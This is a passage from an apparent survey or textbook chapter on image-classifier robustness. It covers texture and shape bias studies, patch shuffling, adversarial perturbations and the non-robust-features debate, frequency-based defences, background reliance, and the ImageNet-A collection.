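Silhouettes and line drawings were harder for the networks than for people, but they look very unlike photographs, so the networks might have failed for that reason alone. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used style transfer to keep the statistics of the images more natural. On the resulting images, ten people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

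They then asked whether a network could learn to use shape if texture stopped predicting the label. To test this, they created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The table gives top-5 accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
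|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The BagNet with 9-pixel patches learned little from the repainted pictures, so repainting had removed most of the smallest local cues. ResNet-50 still learned to classify them, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The same design can therefore rely on either shape or texture, depending on its training images. The network had already learned ImageNet before it was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which makes its 82.6% on ordinary photographs less impressive.

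### Three objections and a different test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the "texture" in the cue-conflict images contains other cues, including colour and small shapes. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so their bottle texture is a picture of many bottles. A network that labels the image "bottle" may have recognised one of them by its outline.

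Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the picture than the object does. In the original study, Geirhos and colleagues tested images with the textures cut to the object's outline and the background left white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, which supports this objection.

The last objection is that people answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes. In a control experiment, people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to choose the texture. That could mean they can't ignore shape, or that many of the textures were hard to identify.

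Even without these flaws, a test with conflicting cues measures which cue determines the answer when both are present. To measure how much accuracy depends on each cue, Burgert and colleagues weakened one at a time in ordinary photographs. They used 50 images from each of the same 16 categories. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from written category names. The table gives relative accuracy, with accuracy on the unaltered images in the last column.

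| Classifier | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Greyscale | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% | 93% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% | 94% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% | 86% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% | 93% |
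| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% | 94% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture suppressed but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, more than doubled the same architecture's score after the 6 × 6 shuffle. EfficientNet did badly despite modern training, so the training method doesn't fully explain the results.

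### How far the suppression results go

For most categories, Burgert and colleagues tested models on the validation images that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These images probably show clear objects with several good cues, so a model may still recognize the object when one cue is removed. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the mean relative accuracy of a ResNet-50 was 62% with texture suppressed and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The 80% therefore understates the importance of texture, though part of the difference may come from the narrower classes, since telling two breeds of dog apart can depend on the coat. The shuffle still reduced accuracy more than the filter did in 88% of the classes.

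A larger problem is that the alterations are not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. The network may have lost less accuracy under the filter partly because the filter removed less of the texture than the shuffle removed of the shape. Comparisons between classifiers in the same column of the table are more reliable than comparisons between columns, because all the classifiers in a column were tested on the same alteration.

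The seams between shuffled squares matter too. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the borders of the squares from a shuffled image and laid them over the original, leaving its contents in place.

| Classifier | Grid | Borders only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 × 8 | 55% | 34% |
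| ConvNeXt V2 | 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

For the standard ResNet-50, the borders alone caused about half of the accuracy loss on the 8 × 8 grid. They also interrupt the object's contours a little, so some of that loss may come from damaged shape. The two ResNet-50s tolerated the borders equally well on this grid, but the one with modern training did much better on the full shuffle, so its advantage does not come only from ignoring the borders.

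Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter isolates texture or shape completely, and that artefacts may affect the results. They add that some modern augmentation resembles patch shuffling and could help networks trained with it. Their scoring rule also lowered the scores, because it counted a correct answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the most probable answer instead, the standard ResNet-50's score after the 6 × 6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXt V2's from 65% to 75%.

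A good score on shuffled images also does not prove that a classifier relies on texture. Luo and colleagues interpreted it that way because texture survives the shuffling. By that reasoning, the people in Burgert and colleagues' table rely on texture more than any of the networks do, which contradicts other evidence about human vision. They probably recognised a wheel or a beak and worked out the rest. The shuffle measures how well a classifier identifies objects from disconnected fragments, and CLIP's 76% does not show that it uses the same method as people.

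### Why fine shuffling defeats ResNet-50

If patches 33 pixels wide are enough for 87.6% top-5 accuracy, it seems odd that squares 37 pixels wide should defeat an ordinary ResNet-50. Part of the answer is that patch shuffling does not simply rearrange a BagNet's patches. They overlap and cover the whole image, so many of them lie across a cut. If the squares are w pixels wide and the patches q pixels wide, the share of possible patch positions that avoid every cut is

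((w − q + 1) / w)², for q no larger than w

| Grid | Width of squares | 9-pixel patches intact | 17-pixel patches intact | 33-pixel patches intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 75 pixels | 80% | 62% | 33% |
| 6 × 6 | 37 pixels | 61% | 32% | 2% |
| 8 × 8 | 28 pixels | 51% | 18% | 0% |

After a 6 × 6 shuffle, only about 2% of the 33-pixel patches still show an intact piece of the original photograph, so even the BagNet that uses these patches and ignores their arrangement could fail. Brendel and Bethge noted more generally that overlapping patches make it hard to scramble an image without changing the features themselves.

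ResNet-50 is more exposed to the cuts. Each unit in its last convolutional layer can receive input from an area 443 pixels wide, which is larger than the whole image (Yang, An and colleagues, 2020, *Localizing Interpretable Multi-scale informative Patches Derived from Media Classification Task*). Distant pixels may have little influence in practice, but no unit is guaranteed to be unaffected by the cuts.

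The models also differ in training, because a BagNet has to learn from small patches alone, while ResNet-50 can use larger parts and doesn't have to learn to work without them. The fall from 83% to 28% between the 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 shuffles suggests that ResNet-50 depends heavily on parts that fit into a 75-pixel square but not a 37-pixel one, although the extra seams in the finer grid may also contribute.

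These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. BagNets show that small local cues can be enough for ImageNet, and the shuffling results show that ResNet-50 learned to use larger ones too. Some of the disagreement is about terms, since Geirhos and colleagues treat each small bottle in a picture full of bottles as part of a "texture", while Burgert and colleagues treat it as a "local shape". The two studies do differ on the shape of the whole object. On cue-conflict images, people followed that shape far more often than the networks did. But the 3 × 3 shuffle, which breaks up the object's outline, lowered people's accuracy less than the standard ResNet-50's, so that test gives no evidence that people depend on the outline more than networks do.

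### Shuffling features inside the network

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided seams by shuffling later in the computation. They trained a first network whose units each covered a limited area, from 11 to 227 pixels wide, then froze it. A second network learned to combine the first one's outputs across the image. The researchers could shuffle the positions of those outputs before the second network received them, which moved features around without cutting through them.

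The experiments used three image collections: ImageNet, animal photographs in 50 classes, and hand-drawn sketches in 125 classes. When the first network covered only small areas of the image, a second network that received the features in their correct arrangement greatly improved accuracy on sketches but helped much less on ImageNet and the animal photographs. When the features were in a fixed scrambled order throughout training, the gain on sketches shrank and the gains on the other two collections disappeared.

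When Farahat and colleagues also shuffled the features only at test time, accuracy fell severely on sketches, less on ImageNet, and only slightly on the animals. Random shuffling gives the second network input unlike anything in its training, so some loss would occur even if arrangement carried no information. But swapping only neighbouring features reduced accuracy much less, which suggests that the larger arrangement did matter.

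Within ImageNet, the effect of shuffling depended on the class. For the network with 11-pixel areas, some classes kept 91% of their score and others only 5%. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebras were among the least affected, and water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts among the most. The dataset average therefore doesn't show the large differences between objects with a distinctive surface and objects made of ordinary parts in a particular layout.

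Widening the first network's areas beyond 47 pixels, about 4% of the image, helped little, even on sketches. Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and they found no evidence that the networks capture an object's global shape. The intermediate size agrees with what the shuffling results suggest for ResNet-50, although the study's networks were purpose-built and the ordinary ResNet-50 may differ.

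### Cleaner images and a different score

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a new benchmark, supported part of the revision. It found that people recognised the intended shape in cue-conflict images 78% of the time, but the intended texture only 42% of the time. People's strong shape bias in the original experiment may therefore be partly due to unclear textures.

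When all of ImageNet's labels were allowed, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested gave the shape's label for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture's label for 21%. The other answers, about three quarters, matched neither cue, so they would not count towards the shape bias. The original test allows only 16 categories, which raises both percentages but can make a network's second or third choice count as its answer.

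The ratio also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Shape bias can rise just because a network has become worse at recognising textures. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026), which still uses cue-conflict images, reports that ResNet-50 had a "texture bias" of 55% and identified 19% of the shapes. If both figures are shares of all images, texture accounts for 74% of the answers that matched either cue, which is close to the 78% reported in 2018.

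Kim and colleagues tested shape and texture in separate images instead of combining conflicting cues in one image. White contours on black show the shape, and rearranged patches from inside the object show the texture. For each cue, they averaged 1/r over the images, where r is the correct label's place in the network's ranking, so a correct label in second place scores 0.5. Texture made up 49% of the combined score for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those that were better at using either cue also tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

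This supports Burgert and colleagues' claim that ResNet-50 has no strong preference for texture, but the figure of 49% depends on the objects in the test. Kim and colleagues chose objects that are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, for the shape images, and objects that are easy to recognise by texture, such as strawberries, for the texture images. A different selection could raise or lower the figure. Kim and colleagues also judged tests partly by whether they detected the shape preference that certain training methods should produce, and criticised Burgert and colleagues' test for failing to detect it. That criticism is sound only if those methods do produce a shape preference.

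### Shape bias and robustness to corruptions

The texture debate attracted attention partly because relying on shape seemed likely to make networks more robust. Noise and snow disturb fine texture more than outlines, so a network that uses outlines should lose less accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues found that training ResNet-50 on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, and they credited the shape-based representation. But the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone, which had a shape bias of 81%, had an error of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. It was also less accurate on clean photographs, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

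Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, separated shape bias from the effects of repainting. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, along with edge maps (line drawings that a program extracts from photographs), repainted images, or combinations of these. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, and the average accuracy over 15 corruptions.

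| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network gave half as many shape answers as the one trained on edge maps. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting helps because it is strong data augmentation, and that the increased shape bias is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as paintings, so the unusual look of the paintings was not essential.

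These results refute the idea that more shape bias is enough to make a network robust. Noise can create false edges and blur can remove real ones, which may be a particular problem for networks that learned from clean line drawings. Some other way of using shape might therefore still help.

Mummadi and colleagues also took the network trained only on photographs and retrained just the parameters that scale and shift the signals in its normalisation layers, leaving its filters unchanged. After retraining on blurred images, its accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%. Similar retraining on repainted images raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. These results suggest that the original filters could already detect cues that survive blur and repainting, but training on ordinary photographs had given those cues little weight.

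## Perturbations and images chosen to make a classifier fail

An adversarial perturbation targets one particular classifier, unlike blurring, shuffling and repainting, and can drastically reduce its accuracy without visibly changing the picture. In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023) tested a ResNet-50 whose accuracy fell from 94.1% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 0.0% after a standard attack.

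Researchers disagree about what causes this loss of accuracy. The attacker may have reversed a cue that really predicts the label, which would make the loss an extreme case of a broken correlation. Or the attacker may have exploited a flaw in the network unrelated to its training images.

### How the search works

For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the permitted image x′ on which the classifier's loss L is highest:

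maximise L(x′, y), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d measures the distance between the two images, and ε is the largest distance allowed. Under the L∞ distance, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 distance, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. The distance measure and ε make up the threat model, and a robust accuracy means little unless both are stated.

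The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the original image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows in which direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. Under the L∞ distance, it then moves every value by a small step α in that direction. If a value has moved more than ε from the original, the program sets it back to the limit. It then computes a new gradient and repeats:

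xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π means that any change beyond the limit is set back to the limit. A typical attack on CIFAR-10 takes ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, which is about 3% of the range from black (0) to white (1). An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead.

A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at 1,024 pixels. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results, and answers "cow" if the total is positive. For one image the total is 1. The attacker changes every number by 0.01, which is 1% of the range, always in the direction that lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0005, but all 3,072 together lower it by 1.54, to −0.54, so the classifier no longer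 answers "cow".

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.03. The perturbation found by search is √3,072, or about 55, times as effective. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is about 388. Under the L∞ distance, an attacker can lower a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Under L2, the attacker can lower it by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

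Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the program first looks for damaging perturbations and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to classify the perturbed images correctly:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(x′, y) over permitted x′ ]

### Cues that predict the label but break easily

The linear example doesn't explain why training would give weight to thousands of tiny patterns that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that training gives them weight because they predict the label on new images as well as on the training set.

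They define this for two classes, with y equal to +1 or −1. A cue is a number h(x) computed from the image and scaled to have an average of zero. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · h(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image in the most harmful permitted way:

average of [ min y · h(x + δ) over permitted δ ] > 0

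Ilyas and colleagues use the term "non-robust feature" for a cue that is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training does not penalize a classifier for relying on such cues, because the loss depends only on unaltered images.

To test the idea, they tried to remove the fragile cues from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network, which should rely mainly on robust cues, and recorded its last-layer code for each training image. For each image, they then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen picture until the network gave it nearly the same code. They gave the adjusted picture the label of the image whose code it matched. Any cue the robust network did not use came from the random starting picture and so carried no information about the label.

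They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they used the same procedure to build another dataset from an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks limited in L2 norm.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
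| Ordinary, on pictures built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures made an ordinarily trained network considerably more robust, and the control rules out the procedure itself as the reason. The new network was still much less robust than the one that supplied the codes, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting and partly to the difference between the artificial training pictures and real test images.

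In their other experiment, they perturbed each training image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the image with that label. The L2 limit of 0.5 meant that each pixel value typically changed by 0.9% of its range, so a person would see normal pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

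With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. In a harder variant, every class received the label of the next class on the list, so all cats were labeled "deer". A network that learned outlines from these training images would call a new cat a deer and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes. It must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, even though the visible shapes in each class were consistently paired with the wrong label.

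Fragile cues would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. If both networks learned from similar pictures, they probably learned many of the same cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the collection with shifted labels. The original network's perturbations more often fooled the designs that learned more from this collection. The explanation predicts this pattern, though five designs is a small sample.

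### Perturbations that carry no useful cue

The online journal *Distill* published comments on this work, with replies, in August 2019. One comment concerns the random labels. A small perturbation can still push a robust cue slightly towards the new label, and when the labels are otherwise random, even a faint robust cue is informative.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with ten cues from a robust linear classifier. A linear model limited to these cues and trained on the randomly labelled collection reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images. Guessing gives 10%, so leakage explains at least a quarter of the new network's advantage over guessing. With shifted labels, the same model reached only 6.8%, below chance. The 43.7% accuracy from shifted labels is therefore much better evidence for fragile cues than the 63.3% from random labels, and Goh agrees that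 fragile cues plausibly explain most of the 43.7%.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) raised a different objection, about the definition of such features. Adding a robust, useful cue to a fragile, useless one gives a sum that counts as both useful and fragile, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee that anything fragile is predictive. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a sum could not produce their results. An attacker would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on shifted labels would link the useful part with the wrong class and fail on normal images, which theirs did not.

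The most important comment came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built perturbations that work without any useful cue. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks and searched for changes that would make the target network answer "plane" while the other ten still answered "dog":

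minimise L_target(x′, plane) + average of L_other(x′, dog)

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using both PGD and the new attack. The last two columns of the table show how a new network trained on the perturbed images classifies normal ones. It gives the correct label if it learned from the perturbations, and the next label on the list if it learned from what people see in the images.

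| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Gives the correct label | Gives the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but they hardly affected other networks, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the real classes. An attack can therefore bring accuracy close to zero without changing any cue that generally predicts the label.

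Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile cues in the data. The images were entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two classes even if an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. It was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

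Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that fragile cues exist and that standard attacks use them, not that these cues explain all adversarial perturbations. On their account, removing flaws such as overfitting would therefore not make networks robust. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations without useful cues did not fool other networks.

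This seems right, but the reply by Engstrom and colleagues is weaker where it says that networks trained on shifted labels rely more on the fragile cues than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's table supports this for PGD under the L2 distance, with 33.2% for the fragile cues and 27.3% for the visible ones. Under L∞ the order reverses, with 23.7% for the fragile cues and 40.4% for the visible ones. The result evidently depends on the perturbations, and Nakkiran's L2 limit was five times that of Ilyas and colleagues.

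### Tests of the claim since 2023

A predictive pattern might be useful only to a network that trains on labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this by training networks with three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with normal images.

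The training images came from the code-matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on images with robust cues kept at least 79% of normal accuracy under every training method. Networks trained on images with fragile cues did well with ordinary supervised training but kept as little as 31% of normal accuracy under the other methods. Perturbations also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design.

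The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that fragile cues are less general than outlines and colours. They conclude that these cues are shortcuts of supervised training and not "real" features. But training without labels does not particularly favour keeping a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting labels. The result is therefore compatible with the original claim, which was about predicting labels.

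They also questioned how robust a network becomes when trained on the robust pictures, and tested this with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. At an L2 limit of 0.5, a network trained on such pictures kept 18.9% accuracy, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. With label-free training, however, accuracy under attack fell as low as 0.2% at an L∞ limit of 4/255. Robustness therefore depends on the training method as well as the training pictures.

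Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may cause these failures. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent 100 cues in superposition, meaning that their directions overlap slightly. When one cue is present, it slightly activates the others. This rarely matters, because few cues occur at once and the network can learn to ignore weak signals. But an attacker can activate many unrelated cues slightly, so that their overlaps add up, much as the pixel changes do in the linear example.

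In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition through the training data. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced it. For ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, they had only indirect evidence, from a second program designed to break a network's codes down into separate cues. The program worked better on the adversarially trained networks, as expected if they had less superposition. Nobody can yet change superposition directly in networks like these, so the evidence that it causes real adversarial failures is incomplete.

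Superposition and fragile cues are compatible explanations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled, perturbed images because the perturbations activate combinations of cues that are useful in themselves. They also write that there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism.

Work from 2026 mostly treats the fragile-cue account as true of some perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use fragile cues from "adversarial bugs" that do not, a distinction needed to account for Nakkiran's experiment. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the relabelling experiment to medical images and finds that fragile cues predict the label there too. The extended experiment uses random target labels, so some robust cues may have leaked into the perturbations, as Goh showed for CIFAR-10.

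Fragile cues may cause mistakes even without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that fragile cues mislead the standard networks on them. Any two classifiers make some different mistakes, so the existence of such images proves little, and the argument depends on the paper's causal evidence that the fragile cues are responsible.

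### Why removing high frequencies is no defence

Adversarial perturbations often look like fine noise. Several groups therefore proposed JPEG compression, which discards much of an image's high-frequency content, as a simple defence.

Yin and colleagues used PGD to perturb every test image and measured the frequencies of the perturbations that succeeded. For an ordinarily trained network, these perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They contained a larger share of fine detail than natural images do, but also coarser patterns.

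A filter that removes high frequencies stops the perturbations an attacker would have found without it, but the attacker can search again among the remaining frequencies. Yin and colleagues' heat map showed that the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the very lowest of these, so the new search should succeed easily. Tan and colleagues also note that attackers can restrict perturbations to low frequencies.

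Visible changes can make a classifier fail without an elaborate search. Some single wave patterns, added to images at an L2 size of 24, cut an ImageNet network's accuracy to below 10%. This changes a typical pixel value by about a tenth of the range, which makes the stripes easy to see but leaves the object easy to see too.

The perturbations that succeeded against an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, like natural images. Such a network is less sensitive to fine detail, so an attacker has to change broader structures. Yin and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these spectra, because they depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation.

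Robustness also depends on more than frequency. Tan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images in which every frequency component kept its phase but had the same amplitude. It scored 87.2% on unaltered images. Under PGD attack it scored 15.2%, while the ordinary network scored 0.0%. The training images still contained all frequencies, so this gain did not come from removing any.

### Robust networks that rely more on backgrounds

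Even if adversarial training discourages a classifier from using fragile cues, the classifier can still rely on spurious cues that small perturbations don't remove. For example, it might use a meadow in the background to identify a cow, and changing each pixel by 1% can't turn the meadow into a beach.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows for linear models that adversarial training can increase the use of spurious cues. For example, suppose shape s and background b are both +1 for every cow in the training data and −1 for every camel. The scores s and 0.5s + 0.5b then give the same answers with the same margins. An attacker who can change the input by an L2 distance of at most ε can lower the first score by ε but the second by only 0.71ε, because the change has to be split between two cues. Adversarial training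 therefore favours using the background as well as the shape.

Under the L∞ distance, changing both cues by ε is no larger a change than changing one, so the attacker can change both, and both scores fall by ε. Adding the background helps only if it has a larger scale than the shape. If b were +3 or −3, the score 0.5s + b/6 would have the same margin as before, and the attacker could lower it by only 0.67ε.

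Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, all ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s, half trained against L2 attacks and half against L∞ attacks, at five strengths each. On ImageNet-9, they compared accuracy on same-class and random-class backgrounds. On Waterbirds, they retrained each network's last layer and compared accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings with accuracy on birds in the wrong ones. The table shows how many of these networks lost more accuracy than an ordinarily trained network of the same design when the background no longer matched.

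| Test | Trained against L2 attacks | Trained against L∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Adversarial training with L2 attacks clearly makes classifiers rely more on backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained against the strongest L2 attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy on ImageNet-9 when the background's class changed, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. For L∞ training, the counts are close to what chance would produce, so the paper's general claim that adversarially trained classifiers rely more on backgrounds is too broad. The linear model predicts this difference between L2 and L∞ training.

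Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on normal images, which could explain some of their losses on other tests. Moayeri and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each network's accuracy on an altered test by its ImageNet accuracy. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, this ratio was about the same for all networks. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took of household objects in their homes, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to broken correlations between objects and backgrounds, since ObjectNet changes the usual backgrounds and corruptions do not. But ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint, which alters the visible outline, so backgrounds may account for only part of the difference.

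A spurious correlation can even make a network more robust to attacks, provided it also holds in the test data. Moayeri and colleagues gave most CIFAR-10 images from five classes a slight red tint and most images from the other five a slight green tint. The more closely the tint matched the label in training, the more accurate the network was under attack on test images tinted the same way. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on unperturbed images. The tint is an artificial cue, but the experiment shows that removing a spurious correlation does not necessarily make a network more robust to attacks, and that high accuracy under attack is not evidence that a network ignores such correlations.

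### Photographs that a classifier got wrong

Researchers can also look for failures by choosing among existing photographs instead of altering pixels. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) did this in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to build ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They chose the classes so that confusing one with another would be a serious mistake.

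For the class "dragonfly", they downloaded 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, and 8,925 remained after a basic filter. They discarded a picture if either of two ResNet-50s classified any of ten crops of it correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often the same confusion between classes could occur. This left 1,452 pictures, from which they chose 80 by hand, checking that each was clear and showed only one class.

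A ResNet-50 of the same kind must do very badly on this collection, because the images were chosen for its mistakes. The failures of other networks are more informative. A DenseNet-121 got about 2% right, a ResNet-152 6.1% and the larger ResNeXt-101 7.3%, although ordinary classifiers usually exceeded 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. These 2019 scores, for networks trained on ImageNet, don't measure how often such networks fail in practice, since the test images were so heavily selected that fewer than one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly pictures were included.

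Adversarial training raised the accuracy of a ResNeXt-50 on ImageNet-A only from 1.3% to 2.7%, and lowered its accuracy on normal photographs from 89.2% to 81.9%. Adding random noise to the training images raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to 2.1%, so more than half of the gain did not require adversarial images. Training only on repainted images also gave 2.1%. Changing the design of a ResNeXt-101 so that it reweights its filters according to the whole image raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A by about ten percentage points.

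Some of the mistakes seem to come from learned correlations that do not hold in these images. Networks associated wooden surfaces with nails, snow with shovels and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and one classified a black and white dragonfly as a skunk. Other mistakes are harder to explain this way, such as when the prediction changed to "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel" in successive pictures of the same swimming alligator. Hendrycks and colleagues identified these patterns by looking through tens of thousands of photographs, without changing one cue at a time, so the collection cannot be used to determine what share of the errors comes from backgrounds.

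## New photographs, new places and new hospitals

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a classifier got wrong, so it can't show how much accuracy classifiers lose on ordinary new pictures. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues built new test sets by repeating, as closely as they could, the steps that had produced the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They then tested existing classifiers on the new pictures, which ought to have caused no loss of accuracy.

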